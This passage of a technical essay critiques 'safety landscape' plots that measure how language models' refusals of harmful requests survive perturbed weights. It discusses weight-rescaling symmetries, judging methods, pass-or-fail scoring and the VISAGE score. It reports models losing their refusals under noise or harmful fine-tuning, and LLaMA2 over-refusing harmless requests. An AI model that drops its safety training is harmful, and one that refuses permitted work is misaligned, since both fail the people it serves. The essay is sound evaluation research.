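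Each head can have two factors of its own and each neuron can have one, so LLaMA2-7B has 2,048 free factors for its heads and 352,256 for its neurons. In Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, groups of four query heads share one key head and one value head, so each group has one factor for each attention pair. If a model adds a constant (bias) to its queries, keys or values, that constant needs the same factor as the corresponding weights.

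RMSNorm's gains allow another exact rescaling. Doubling one gain and halving every weight that multiplies the resulting activation leaves the output unchanged. Some newer models also normalize queries and keys before comparing them, so rescaling the query matrix alone has no effect on the output.

None of these factors has an upper limit, so a safety basin, taken literally as a region of weight space, extends infinitely far along hundreds of thousands of curved paths. A straight slice shows almost none of this.

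The problem is worst when noise is set in absolute units, as Chen and colleagues do. If the query and key matrices both have a typical weight of 0.02, noise of σ = 0.003 is 15% of the typical weight in each. Dividing the query matrix by 10 and multiplying the key matrix by 10 doesn't change the model's outputs, but the same noise is then 150% of the typical query weight and 1.5% of the typical key weight. The relative error in the comparison of queries and keys rises from about 21% to 150%.

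### Rotations and rotary position embeddings

Rescaling weights is the simplest way to build a twin, a model with different weights but the same outputs. Another way is to mix the coordinates within an attention head. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) explains that one can multiply the query weights by the inverse of any invertible matrix g and the key weights by the transpose of g, and the two cancel whenever a query is compared with a key. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) applies the same matrix to queries and keys, so it allows only rotations and reflections for them. Both papers allow any invertible matrix for values and outputs.

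Rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen models use, remove most of the freedom to change query and key coordinates without changing what the model computes. RoPE splits a head's coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position in the text. A change of coordinates leaves the attention scores unchanged only if applying it before these rotations gives the same result as applying it after them. Bento and Seabra (2026), in *Gauge Quant*, show that this leaves one free angle for each pair. Each pair can also have its own scale, since rotation doesn't change a pair's length. A head in LLaMA2-7B has 128 coordinates, so the number of free parameters drops from 16,384 to 128. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) studies when two attention layers compute the same function, and derives the RoPE case from a general theorem about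 the independence of heads.

RoPE does not act on values, so it does not shrink the value-output family. In the feed-forward layers, SwiGLU acts on each neuron separately, which rules out rotations that mix neurons. Bento and Seabra can still rotate the neurons' outputs, but only by adding the rotation as an extra step when the model runs.

Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) calculate in *Hide & Seek* that such symmetries make half the weights of a single-head attention layer redundant. With 32 heads, the redundant share falls to 1 weight in 64, and RoPE halves it again, to under 1%. This small share doesn't limit how much the symmetries can distort a plot, because two models with identical outputs can have weights arbitrarily far apart.

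### What normalization cancels

Layer-wise normalization does remove the simplest ambiguity, and the proof is short. Let θᵢ be the model's matrices and let the twin have matrices cᵢθᵢ with positive factors cᵢ, chosen so that the output is the same whatever values the θᵢ take. Use the same random numbers gᵢ for both models. The twin's normalized direction is

d′ᵢ = gᵢ·‖cᵢθᵢ‖/‖gᵢ‖ = cᵢ·dᵢ

so the altered twin has the matrices

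cᵢθᵢ + α·cᵢdᵢ = cᵢ·(θᵢ + α·dᵢ)

Altering the twin therefore gives the same result as altering the model and then taking its twin. The altered model and the altered twin give the same answers at every α, so their curves are identical. The argument works only if a single factor scales the whole matrix, because only a single factor can be taken outside the norm.

The table applies the same reasoning to the other rules and rescalings. Filter-wise normalization here treats each row as a filter, and the last column covers noise proportional to the size of each individual weight.

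| Difference between the twins | No normalization | Layer-wise | Filter-wise | Per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one factor per matrix | changes | same | same | same |
| query-key, a factor per head | changes | changes | same | same |
| value-output, a factor per head | changes | changes | changes | same |
| up-down, a factor per neuron | changes | changes | changes | same |
| value-output, a rotation per head | same on average | same on average | changes | changes |
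| value-output, any invertible matrix | changes | changes | changes | changes |

Rotations reverse the ranking of the rules. A rotation preserves the norm of a matrix, and rotated Gaussian noise is still Gaussian noise, so layer-wise plots of models that differ only by a rotation agree when averaged over enough directions. Noise proportional to each weight affects these models differently. For example, a value matrix might have 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, followed by an identity output matrix. The noise leaves the zeros at zero, so the second output receives nothing from the first input. Rotating the head's coordinates by 45 degrees spreads the large entry over both rows. At α = 0.1, noise on the value matrix then adds about 7 times the first input to the second output, which should equal the second input.

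### A model that defeats both normalizations

A model with two neurons can show how layer-wise and filter-wise normalization fail. Its up matrix is the 2 × 2 identity, its down matrix is the row (1, 1), and both gates are held at 1, so the model adds its two inputs. Multiplying neuron 1's incoming weights by 100 and dividing its outgoing weight by 100 changes the up matrix's diagonal to 100 and 1 and the down row to (0.01, 1). The rescaled model still adds its inputs.

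At α = 0.1, layer-wise noise on the original up matrix has a norm of 0.1 × √2. Spread over four entries, that is about 0.07 per entry. The twin's up matrix has a norm of 100, so each of its entries changes by about 5. The table lists all four nonzero weights with the typical size of the noise.

| Weight | Original, either rule | Twin, layer-wise | Twin, filter-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| into neuron 1 | 1 ± 0.07 | 100 ± 5 | 100 ± 7 |
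| into neuron 2 | 1 ± 0.07 | 1 ± 5 | 1 ± 0.07 |
| out of neuron 1 | 1 ± 0.1 | 0.01 ± 0.07 | 0.01 ± 0.07 |
| out of neuron 2 | 1 ± 0.1 | 1 ± 0.07 | 1 ± 0.07 |

Under the layer-wise rule, rescaling neuron 1 causes the noise to destroy neuron 2's signal, even though neuron 2's weights have not changed. The filter-wise rule prevents this in the up matrix, where each neuron has its own row, but fails in the down matrix, where both neurons share a row. There, the noise on neuron 1's outgoing weight is seven times the weight. Because that neuron's signal is now 100 times larger, the first input enters the sum with an error of about 7 instead of 0.1. Treating the down matrix's columns as filters would fix this case, and making the noise proportional to each weight avoids the problem altogether.

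A layer with 11,008 neurons dilutes the effect but doesn't remove it. If the neurons start out alike and neuron j gets the factor cⱼ, layer-wise noise on the up and down matrices disturbs the layer's output more strongly by a factor of

√(mean of cⱼ² × mean of 1/cⱼ²)

Multiplying 1% of the neurons by 100 makes this factor about 10. Doubling half of the neurons and halving the other half makes it 2.1. If these matrices alone determined where refusals fail, an edge at α = 0.3 would move to 0.03 in the first case, which is less than one grid step on Peng and colleagues' plots, and to 0.14 in the second.

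The formula never gives less than 1, and it equals 1 only when all the factors are the same. So this method can make the basin arbitrarily narrow, but it can widen it only up to a limit, reached when every neuron has the same ratio of incoming to outgoing norm.

### Measures built to ignore rescaling

Several researchers have tried to define flatness so that twins get the same score. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, multiply the curvature for each layer by the layer's squared norm:

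‖θ_l‖² · λ_max(H_l)

H_l is the part of the Hessian for layer l. Multiplying the layer by c multiplies its squared norm by c² and divides its curvature by c², so their product stays the same. For the first weight of the two-weight model, this product is w₁² × 2w₂² = 2 everywhere on the curve. A second version uses the trace instead of the largest eigenvalue.

To test their measure, they trained LeNet5, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with different starting weights and batch sizes. The trace version of the measure for the last hidden layer had a correlation of 0.91 with the gap between training and test error. They then rescaled the layers by random factors between 5 and 25. Their measure kept its correlation with the gap, while the plain Hessian measures lost most of theirs.

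The trace version is closely related to a safety plot. For a smooth loss, the average curvature along layer-wise normalized random directions is the sum over layers of ‖θ_l‖²·tr(H_l)/n_l, where n_l is the number of weights in the layer. This is Petzka and colleagues' measure with each layer's term divided by the layer's size, and both change when neurons are rescaled by different factors. Petzka and colleagues point out this weakness and offer another measure for single neurons, wᵀHw, where w is the vector of weights feeding the neuron. Such rescaling doesn't change this measure, but it only captures curvature along w, which is how the loss curves when the neuron's input weights grow or shrink together.

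Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021, looks for the worst loss within a region that is wide along large weights and narrow along small ones:

max L(θ + δ) − L(θ), subject to ‖δ/|θ|‖ ≤ ρ

Adaptive sharpness scales the allowed change in each weight by that weight's size, so a weight of 0.01 may move only a hundredth as far as a weight of 1. Two models that compute the same function therefore get the same score if their weights differ only by positive factors, even when the factors vary between weights. They can still get different scores if their weights differ by a rotation. Da Silva and colleagues suspect that this sensitivity to rotations is why earlier work found inconsistent results for adaptive sharpness in transformers.

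Da Silva and colleagues' own measure, geodesic sharpness, treats all twins as a single point. It measures step length in a way that is the same for every twin, and it ignores steps that only lead from one twin to another. It also replaces straight lines with geodesics, the straightest available paths in the new geometry. In the simplest case, where a weight u multiplies a weight v, a straight step changes u to u·(1 + Bt), while the geodesic for one of their two ways of measuring length gives u·e^(Bt), which never reaches zero or changes sign. Keeping only the first-order part of the path gives adaptive sharpness. They report that the higher-order part restores a strong correlation with performance on new data, for both text and image transformers.

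Two measures can both be invariant to a symmetry and still disagree about which model is sharper. Da Silva and colleagues use two invariant ways of measuring length, which lead to different formulas for small steps in a simple linear model. One gives the error in the model's coefficients, and the other multiplies each error by the size of its coefficient. Suppose model A has a coefficient of 10 with an error of 0.1, and model B has a coefficient of 1 with an error of 0.5. The first formula gives 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, so B is sharper. The second gives 1 for A and 0.5 for B, so A is sharper. Da Silva and colleagues' measure also treats every change in the full family of query-key symmetries as leaving the function unchanged. In a model with RoPE, most of those changes do alter the function, so the measure would ignore steps that matter.

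Complete invariance may not be desirable for predicting the effects of fine-tuning, because twins, which compute the same function with rescaled weights, respond differently to training. Multiplying one matrix by c and dividing its partner by c shrinks the first matrix's gradient by a factor of c. A step of plain gradient descent then moves that matrix c² times less, relative to its size, and moves its partner c² times more. With Adam, the most common optimizer, these factors are c instead of c², because Adam corrects for the size of the gradient but not for the size of the weights. Kim rescaled a language model with 123.8 million weights partway through training. Its validation loss barely changed at the restart, but by the end its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 3.78 higher than that of the untouched copy.

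A score that is the same for all twins can't predict which of them loses its refusals sooner under a given training recipe. A developer could publish a twin that is awkward to fine-tune, but this would be a weak defence because anyone can rebalance the matrices first. In Kim's experiment, periodic rebalancing during the resumed training brought the perplexity back to within 0.02 of the control.

### Whether trained models differ in this way

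Defenders of these plots can reply that training never produces neurons rescaled by factors of 100. Weight decay gives a reason to believe this, because it penalizes the sum of squared weights and so pushes training towards balanced pairs. For neuron 1 in the example, that sum is 2 in the original and 10,000 in the twin. But rotations don't change the penalty, as Bento and Seabra note, so training may settle on any of the rotated versions. Layer-wise noise is also unaffected by rotations, so in this respect it suits transformers better than the filter-wise rule that worked best on image classifiers.

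Measurements also support the reply. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) reports that balancing the paired matrices in eight public models requires factors between 0.837 and 1.077. Even with unnormalized noise, an imbalance of 0.837 increases the error in a product of two matrices by only about 3%.

But small differences matter when the scores are close. Peng and colleagues rank LLaMA2-7B-chat, with a VISAGE score of 85.3, above Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2, with 82.0. If the ASR jumped from 0 to 100% at the edge of the basin, these scores would put the edges at α = 0.43 and 0.41, a difference of 4%. By the formula for neurons with unequal factors, a typical spread of 14% in the factors cⱼ is enough to produce a 4% difference in noise. Layer-wise normalization wouldn't correct this, and Kim's range for paired matrices doesn't establish how widely the factors of individual neurons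 vary. Meta and Mistral trained their models separately, with their own starting weights and settings, so we have no reason to expect the same spread in both. Li and colleagues found that weight decay reversed which of two networks looked sharper, which suggests that ordinary training choices can matter this much.

Comparisons within one model family are more reliable. Vicuna-7B-v1.5 and LLaMA2-7B-chat both descend from the LLaMA2-7B base model, so their heads and neurons start from the same scales. The same holds for a model before and after a short fine-tuning run. *HarmRLVR* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to make models comply with harmful requests, plots a safety-tuned model next to its harmful versions along layer-normalized random directions. The original model has an ASR of 2.5% at the centre and a wide basin, which almost disappears after the harmful training. A difference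 in weight scale can't explain this change, because the harmful versions already have a high ASR at the centre, where the weights are unperturbed.

Twins also arise after training, when developers compress a model. Some compression tools shift scale between neighbouring matrices or rotate a model's internal coordinates so that rounding the weights afterwards does less damage. Bento and Seabra trained LLaMA2-7B briefly in two ways, one of which also learned rotations for the attention and feed-forward layers. Both versions had a perplexity of 4.08 at full precision, but after all weights were rounded to four bits, the version with rotations had 5.45 and the other 13.22. They measured this on a single passage of 2,048 tokens, and the two versions aren't strictly twins because the feed-forward rotation runs as an extra step. Still, rounding changes every weight only slightly, and the harm it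 did depended heavily on the choice of coordinates.

### A direct test

To check whether weight scaling affects how flat or sharp a particular model looks, someone could rescale its weights without changing its outputs and draw the plot again. There seems to be no published test of this kind for refusals.

Kim's audit of gradients provides a template. Kim rewrites a model as a twin meant to give the same outputs, measures the largest difference in the raw scores for the next token, and counts how many predictions change. The quantity of interest is compared only if the outputs agree. For one text classifier, Kim used gradient size to choose 22 attention heads to remove. Two twins made identical predictions, but the sets of heads chosen differed in four heads, and accuracy after removal was 50.9% for one twin and 94.8% for the other. The same problem could affect work on safe fine-tuning that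 selects training examples by gradient size, as Bach and colleagues do, since the ranking of examples might be different for a twin.

For refusals, the test would start from a model such as LLaMA2-7B-chat and use powers of two as factors. Multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent of a floating-point number, so the outputs should match to the last bit unless some number becomes too large or too small for the format. Three rescaled versions would be informative:

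1. One factor for each pair of matrices. The layer-wise curve should coincide with the original when both use the same random numbers, which checks the code.
2. A factor of 2 for half of the neurons in each layer and ½ for the rest. The formula predicts about twice as much disturbance from the up and down matrices, and so a narrower basin.
3. Factors that give every neuron nearly the same ratio of incoming to outgoing norm, and every head nearly the same ratio within its pairs. This shows how far the released weights are from the balanced version.

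The original model also needs a second set of random directions, to show how much the curves vary without any rescaling. With 20 steps, 80 prompts and three directions per curve, the whole test takes 24,000 answers, fewer than a single plane needs.

The third version matters most for the argument about real models. If its curve differs from the original's by no more than the curves from the two sets of random directions differ from each other, the released model is close enough to balanced that its plot can be read without correction. If the basin becomes clearly wider, part of the difference between that model and the others came from how its weights were scaled. Repeating the comparison for Mistral-7B-instruct and LLaMA3-8B-instruct would show whether Peng and colleagues' ranking holds once all the models are balanced in the same way.

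## What refusal counts measure away from the original weights

The attack success rate (ASR) works well for a released chat model, because nearly every answer it gives to a harmful request is either a refusal or an attempt to help. A safety landscape plot applies the same measure to models with altered weights, and many of their answers are garbled text that is neither. The shape of the curve therefore depends partly on how the judge classifies these answers. The curve also stays flat wherever a change in the weights doesn't move any answer from one category to the other.

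### Text without a refusal phrase

Keyword scoring counts every answer without a listed refusal phrase as a successful attack. Peng and colleagues chose this rule because it is the fastest. They cite *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* as evidence that it agrees closely with GPT-4 as a judge, but that evidence comes from models that still wrote coherent sentences.

The rule can count an answer as a success even if it is useless to an attacker. LLaMA2-7B-chat's gibberish at α = ±0.5 counts, and so does its fluent virus tutorial at −0.25. Even in the tutorial, the first step is "identifying the needs of the person or organization you are trying to help", which would not help anyone write a virus. The model has stopped refusing, so it is fair to call this a loss of safety training, but the ASR measures how often the model answers without refusing, not how much harm its answers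 could do.

Random text almost never contains a refusal phrase, so keyword matching gives a model that outputs noise an ASR close to 100%. Every model breaks down if its weights change enough. On a long enough axis, a keyword plot will therefore show ASR rising steeply on both sides of the original weights, even if the model refuses every harmful request until its output becomes incoherent.

To check whether the altered models still wrote properly, Peng and colleagues measured perplexity along one random direction, using the 80 ordinary chat questions of MT-Bench. It stayed low up to |α| = 0.4 and rose beyond that. On a grid of 21 points from −0.5 to 0.5, the two outermost points on each side therefore come from models that no longer write properly. Closer in, a high ASR comes from models that write fluently and don't refuse, which the plot is supposed to detect. But low perplexity doesn't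 prove that the text is sensible, because a model can predict its own repetitions very well and the paper doesn't specify which text it scored. The printed answer at α = −0.25 is more direct evidence, but it covers only one prompt.

Broken text also makes the basins in Chen et al. harder to interpret. They report that the safety basin in their Llama and Qwen models is as wide as the basin for basic capability. If their judge counts gibberish as unsafe, a model that refuses until it can no longer write would produce this pattern. In their Mistral model, the safety basin is much smaller than the basic one, so over some range of noise the model still works but no longer refuses reliably. This is better evidence that safety training can fail without a loss of basic capability.

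Classifying answers with a model produces different mistakes from checking them against a list of phrases. Peng and colleagues repeated their test with Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-weight model that Meta built on LLaMA3 to label text as safe or unsafe. The table shows the expected result of each method for different answers to a harmful request.

| Answer | Keyword rule | Content classifier |
|---|---|---|
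| plain refusal | refused | safe |
| refusal phrase, then full instructions | refused | unsafe |
| fluent and harmful | attack succeeded | unsafe |
| fluent but off the subject | attack succeeded | safe |
| gibberish | attack succeeded | probably safe |

They also tried a second set of prompts, the POSE benchmark, which covers 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. The basin had a similar shape under both judges. These checks show that the flat floor doesn't depend on the list of phrases or on the AdvBench prompts. Near the original weights, the answers that the keyword rule counts as refusals are safe.

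The checks are weaker evidence about the outer walls. If Llama Guard 2 labels gibberish as safe, its curve should fall again where the model breaks down, while the keyword curve stays high. The ASR would then measure compliance only up to the step where the two curves separate. A plot could also show this range directly by counting incoherent answers separately.

### Models that refuse too much

A program that answers every message with "I cannot help with that" has an ASR of 0% at every step, so its plot is a perfectly flat basin. Neither the keyword rule nor Llama Guard 2 would detect a problem, because both count any refusal of a harmful request as safe and neither test includes harmless requests.

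Some real models may score well partly because they refuse too much. Of the models that Peng and colleagues ran with their own default system prompts, LLaMA2-7B-chat has the highest VISAGE score, which they link to its known tendency to refuse harmless requests. System prompts can also raise the score. LLaMA3-8B-instruct scores 81.1 without one and 90.4 with LLaMA2's, which tells the model at some length to be safe. The published ranking uses the 90.4 and so puts LLaMA3 ahead of LLaMA2, which scores 85.3. With no system prompt for either model, LLaMA3 scores 81.1 and LLaMA2 scores 80.7. The borrowed prompt may make LLaMA3 better at recognizing harmful requests, or it may make the model decline more requests of every kind. Either change would lower the ASR.

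One of the printed outputs suggests the second possibility. The copy of LLaMA2-7B-chat at α = 0.25 refuses to give the virus tutorial but also calls a simple sum unclear. LLaMA2's system prompt tells the model to explain why if a question makes no sense, so the altered model may be applying that instruction to a question that does make sense. This model is fully safe by ASR, but a user would find it nearly useless.

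The remedy is to give each altered model harmless prompts as well, and to count refusals among them with the same rule. Some should be ordinary questions, and some should sound dangerous without being so, such as how to kill a process on a computer. If the harmless questions have known answers, the same run also shows whether the model still works. Here is how one might read invented results from such a test:

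| Harmful requests refused | Harmless questions refused | Harmless questions answered correctly | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 90% | safe and working |
| 99% | 70% | 25% | refuses nearly everything |
| 10% | 0% | 85% | safety training lost |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | broken |

With the keyword rule alone, the top two rows are identical and the bottom two are nearly identical. Testing 80 harmless prompts along a line as a control adds about 1,600 answers, which doubles the computation. Peng and colleagues did not run this control.

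Unnecessary refusals also matter when comparing models after fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues begin their sequence of training tasks with Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, to reduce excessive refusals. In their experiment on Dolly alone, the VISAGE score fell even with the mid-sized gradients that did less harm. Some of that fall may be the intended reduction in unnecessary refusals, but measuring how much would require testing on harmless prompts.

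### How pass-or-fail scoring makes a flat floor

Even with perfect labels, a count of refusals does not show gradual change. Under greedy decoding, the model refuses whenever its margin for refusing over complying is positive, so the count is the same whether that margin is 4 or 0.1.

Suppose every harmful prompt has a margin of 4 at the original weights, and a random step of size α adds Gaussian noise to it with a standard deviation of 20α. The share of prompts that flip from refusal to compliance is the chance that the noise takes the margin below zero:

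Φ(−4/(20α))

The last two columns of the table are for one prompt whose margin falls by one standard deviation. The chance of refusal applies to a model that samples its opening words according to their probabilities, if we assume that it can only refuse or comply.

| α | Standard deviation of the noise | Share of prompts flipped | Margin of the one prompt | Its chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
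| 0 | 0 | 0% | 4 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.003% | 3 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2% | 2 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 16% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 6 | 25% | −2 | 12% |

At α = 0.05, the expected number of flips among 80 prompts is 0.003, so the plot is still flat, but the single prompt's margin has already dropped by a quarter. At α = 0.1, the margin has halved, and the chance of a compliant answer has risen from 2% at the original weights to 12%. Peng and colleagues' greedy decoding would still record a refusal every time, while a service that samples its answers would sometimes comply.

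The same model can also produce a sudden jump in ASR. The table is based on independent noise for each prompt, but one altered model answers all the prompts, and a change that weakens refusals for one harmful request probably weakens them for others. If all 80 margins shift together by 20α·z, with a single random number z for the whole direction, the ASR jumps from 0% to 100% at one point, which is α = 0.2 for z = −1. In the opposite direction the margins grow, and the model never stops refusing. This resembles LLaMA2-7B-chat, which complies at −0.25 and refuses at 0.25. The gradual rise in the table is then an average over many directions, each with a sudden jump at a different point.

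Neither version raises the ASR to 100% on both sides of the centre, because independent noise flips at most half of the prompts and shared noise leaves the ASR low on one side. Something else must cause the second wall, and the obvious candidate is the model's output breaking down into gibberish.

Plots of other pass-or-fail goals have flat stretches for a similar reason. Sullivan and colleagues found large flat regions in the reward surfaces of several video games in which the player scores only by reaching rare goals. The agent's play can change within these regions without changing its score. In one of these games, Private Eye, a wide area of zero reward lies next to a peak that is far from the one the agent had found and much higher.

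A graded measure would show changes that occur while the refusal count stays at its floor. The margin is the simplest, since it requires running the model on each prompt without generating an answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose another in *RAS*. They subtract a safety-trained reference model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful ones, and call the result a refusal direction. They then measure how closely the activations of related models align with this direction on harmful prompts. Scoring five variants of a Qwen model took 561 seconds, including most of the setup, compared with 10,126 seconds for generating and judging answers.

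Across 18 variants of three model families, the score for alignment with the refusal direction had a correlation of 0.93 with 100% minus the attack success rate (ASR). However, a lower score does not always mean a higher ASR. One Gemma variant aligned less well with the refusal direction than the official model did, yet its ASR was 7.6%, compared with 23.0% for the official model.

Huang and colleagues tested fine-tuned variants, but random noise might disturb the activations without affecting refusals, so a safety landscape plot would need a fresh calibration. It should also use the raw alignment rather than the final score, because the final score passes through an S-shaped function that itself creates a flat floor. By their formula, with the default settings and no adjustment between families, a model starts at 97.7 points. A quarter of the drop in alignment that marks a typical unsafe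 model lowers the score only to 92.4, and half lowers it to 77.7.

### Do other abilities have basins?

Peng and colleagues consider the basin unique to safety because their MMLU curves had a different shape. Chen et al. attribute this difference to scoring. They say the MMLU scores came from log-likelihoods, which change smoothly, while the safety scores came from pass-or-fail labels. Chen et al. found basins for capabilities too when they had models generate answers to general-knowledge, mathematics and programming questions and marked each answer right or wrong. A benchmark based on likelihood gave a smooth curve for Qwen2.5-7B.

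This explanation is incomplete. Software usually scores MMLU by taking the letter from A to D that the model gives the highest probability as its answer. This uses likelihoods, but each answer is still right or wrong, so accuracy is a count, like the ASR. If Peng and colleagues scored MMLU this way, both of their curves count pass-or-fail results, and the type of score can't explain why only one of them has a floor.

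The size of the margins can explain why capability and safety curves differ in shape. A hard question may have a margin of only 0.5 between the model's best answer and the next. With the same noise as in the table above, and only two possible answers, 31% of such questions flip at α = 0.05, compared with 0.003% of the prompts with a margin of 4. If a model answers 60 of 100 such questions correctly, about 19 correct answers turn wrong and 12 wrong ones turn right, so its score falls to about 54 at the first grid step. The capability curve has no floor, and a step can by chance raise the score above the original. This could account for the peaks at α = 0.15 and 0.2 that Peng and colleagues saw in two of their three MMLU subjects. Almost no attacks succeed on the original model, so random changes can hardly improve its safety.

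Chen et al. also observe that easier tasks have wider basins, as one would expect if margins set the width. The same order holds in three models that read images, each with about 7 to 11 billion weights. Recognizing text in pictures had the widest basin, while reasoning about charts and refusing harmful requests had narrower ones. In the raw scores for Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics and general knowledge are flatter than safety. They keep their original scores up to a noise level of 0.0015, while safety stays at exactly 100% only up to 0.001.

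Chen et al. argue that their basins are not only an effect of pass-or-fail scoring, because the model's wording changes inside the basin while its answers stay correct. They call this semantic stability. As evidence, they ask the original Qwen2.5-7B and nine noisy copies for a plan to hack a government database, using greedy decoding. All ten refuse, but in different words. One copy declines "that request" in general terms, and another offers advice on cybersecurity instead.

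The example shows that the noise was large enough to change the text. It doesn't rule out the scoring explanation, because a model chooses each word by comparing probabilities, and the margins between them vary widely. Choosing between "this would be illegal" and "it would be illegal" is nearly a tie, so a little noise changes it. The choice between refusing and complying may have a margin many times larger. Noise that flips the close choices but not the refusal would produce these ten answers. Chen et al. acknowledge that a model inside the basin may change only in how confident it is. The test also covers only one prompt, and its stated noise level of 0.01 probably has another misplaced decimal point.

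Two other findings support their position better. Qwen2.5-0.5B has no clear basin although they scored it the same way as the larger models, so pass-or-fail scoring doesn't create a floor by itself. The margins must also be large compared with the effect of the noise, and that is a property of the model.

The other finding comes from a smooth loss. Chen et al. trained a language model of 127 million weights and measured its average prediction error on web text as they added noise. This loss was 3.05 without noise, and the table shows how far it rose:

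| Noise level (× 0.001) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 1.57 | 3.03 | 4.36 |
| Rise if the curve were a parabola | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

The parabola fits the first two steps, but by a noise level of 0.025 the loss has risen three times as much as the parabola predicts. The loss does not depend on a pass-or-fail label, so the steep wall is a real feature of this model. The loss rises from the first step on, so the centre is not quite flat. Scoring the answers as pass or fail would hide this early rise and make the wall look more abrupt.

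The evidence is against a basin unique to safety. Refusing an openly harmful request is an easy decision for a safety-trained model, and easy decisions of any kind withstand more noise. A direct test would plot four curves for one model along one direction: refusal count, average refusal margin, MMLU accuracy and average MMLU margin. If the two margins changed similarly while only the refusal count had a floor, the difference between safety and capability would be the size of their margins at the original weights.

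### What rescaling each curve hides

Chen et al. adjust every curve before plotting it, because scores on different benchmarks have different ranges. They subtract the lowest score on the line, divide by the distance between the lowest and the highest, and subtract the result from one:

plotted value = 1 − (S − S_min)/(S_max − S_min)

The best point on the line then has the value 0 and the worst has the value 1. The raw coding scores of Qwen2.5-7B show the effect, taking 0.89 as the highest score on the line:

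| Noise level (× 0.001) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Plotted value | 0.01 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 1 |

The plotted value of 0 belongs to a noisy copy that did slightly better than the original model, which is at 0.01. Chen et al.'s strict definition of a basin requires a plotted value of exactly 0, so the original model fails it whenever a noisy copy does better. Their statistical test avoids this problem because it uses safety, on which the original already has a perfect score.

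Rescaling also removes each model's starting refusal rate from the plot. Suppose model A refuses all harmful requests at its original weights and none at the end of the axis, while model B refuses 60% at its original weights and 40% at the end. After rescaling, both curves run from 0 to 1, so B's basin looks as deep as A's, even though B complies with 40% of harmful requests without any added noise and its refusal rate falls by only 20 points.

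The height of a curve also depends on the length of the axis. If the plot stops before a model breaks down, the worst score plotted is scaled to 1, and a modest decline looks like a collapse. A value of 1 also means something different for each benchmark. On MMLU, a model that guesses still gets about 25% right, while on coding problems a broken model gets nothing right.

The rescaled plots are convenient for comparing where several abilities start to fail in one model. To compare the safety of different models, a reader needs the raw scores, which Peng and colleagues plot throughout.

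### What VISAGE averages

VISAGE summarizes a curve in one number. To compute it, Peng and colleagues average S_max − S(α) over values of α drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, counting only points where S < S_max, and then average the results over random directions. When S is the ASR, S_max is 100, so a point where 30% of attacks succeed contributes 70 to the average.

The condition S < S_max can be read in two ways. It may restrict the average to points where the ASR is below 100%, or it may only indicate that the difference cannot be negative, in which case the average includes every point. The paper describes the score as the average over "all models we have sampled", which supports the second reading. Elsewhere it describes the score as the average depth within the basin and leaves basin width to future work, which supports the first.

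The choice makes a large difference, as these invented curves show:

| ASR along the line | Average over points below 100% | Average over all points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% up to ±0.1, then 100% | 100 | 20 |
| 0% up to ±0.4, then 100% | 100 | 80 |
| 0% up to ±0.3, then a steady rise to 100% at ±0.5 | 80 | 80 |
| 20% everywhere | 80 | 80 |

Under the literal reading, the score does not depend on the width of a basin with vertical walls. A model that loses all its refusals at α = 0.1 scores 100, higher than one that stays fully safe up to 0.3 and then fails gradually. The average over all points does depend on width, but it also depends on depth and doesn't separate the two. A wide basin with vertical walls, a narrower one with sloping walls, and a model that fails a fifth of the time at every point can all score 80.

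The literal version is also sensitive to a few stray answers. Suppose a line has 21 points, with an ASR of 0% at the 11 nearest the centre and 100% at the other 10. The average of 100 minus the ASR, taken over points with an ASR below 100%, is 100. If one answer in 80 at each outer point contains a refusal phrase by accident, those points have an ASR of 98.75% and enter the average with a value of 1.25 each. These ten answers out of 1,680 lower the score from 100 to 53, while the average over all points rises only from 52.4 to 53.0.

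The published numbers are easier to reconcile with the literal reading. LLaMA2-7B-chat has a VISAGE score of 85.3, so if the score averages over all points, the mean ASR must be 14.7%. But along the direction for which Peng and colleagues plot perplexity, the model no longer writes properly beyond |α| = 0.4. If the keyword rule counts its answers at the four outermost points as successful attacks, those points alone add 19 percentage points to the mean ASR, and the score for this direction can't exceed 81. It would be lower still if the ASR is also high at −0.25, where the model complied with the virus request. This is not conclusive, because 85.3 is an average over three directions and this one may be worse than most.

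A VISAGE score can be converted into the position of an edge, such as α = 0.43 for LLaMA2-7B-chat, only if the score averages over all points. Under the literal reading, a score of 85.3 is compatible with an edge almost anywhere. Bach and colleagues print the same condition in their formula but describe VISAGE as a measure of basin volume, which also fits only the average over all points. They report that a fine-tuned model retains 62% of its original score. That drop is a loss of volume if the average covers all points, but a loss of average depth under the literal reading.

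The formula is uncertain, and so is at least one of the scores. Peng and colleagues give two scores for Vicuna-7B-v1.5, 73.3 and 77.4, without explaining the difference. That 4.1-point difference is larger than the 3.3-point gap between LLaMA2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2.

Peng and colleagues published code that computes VISAGE in the same step as it draws the plot and saves the models' answers to a file. Anyone who runs it can compute both averages from the same answers and see which one matches the published scores. The file also has the data for a more informative summary, which would give the ASR at the original weights and the values of α on each side at which the ASR first exceeds a fixed level such as 20%.

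## How sampling noise affects the curves

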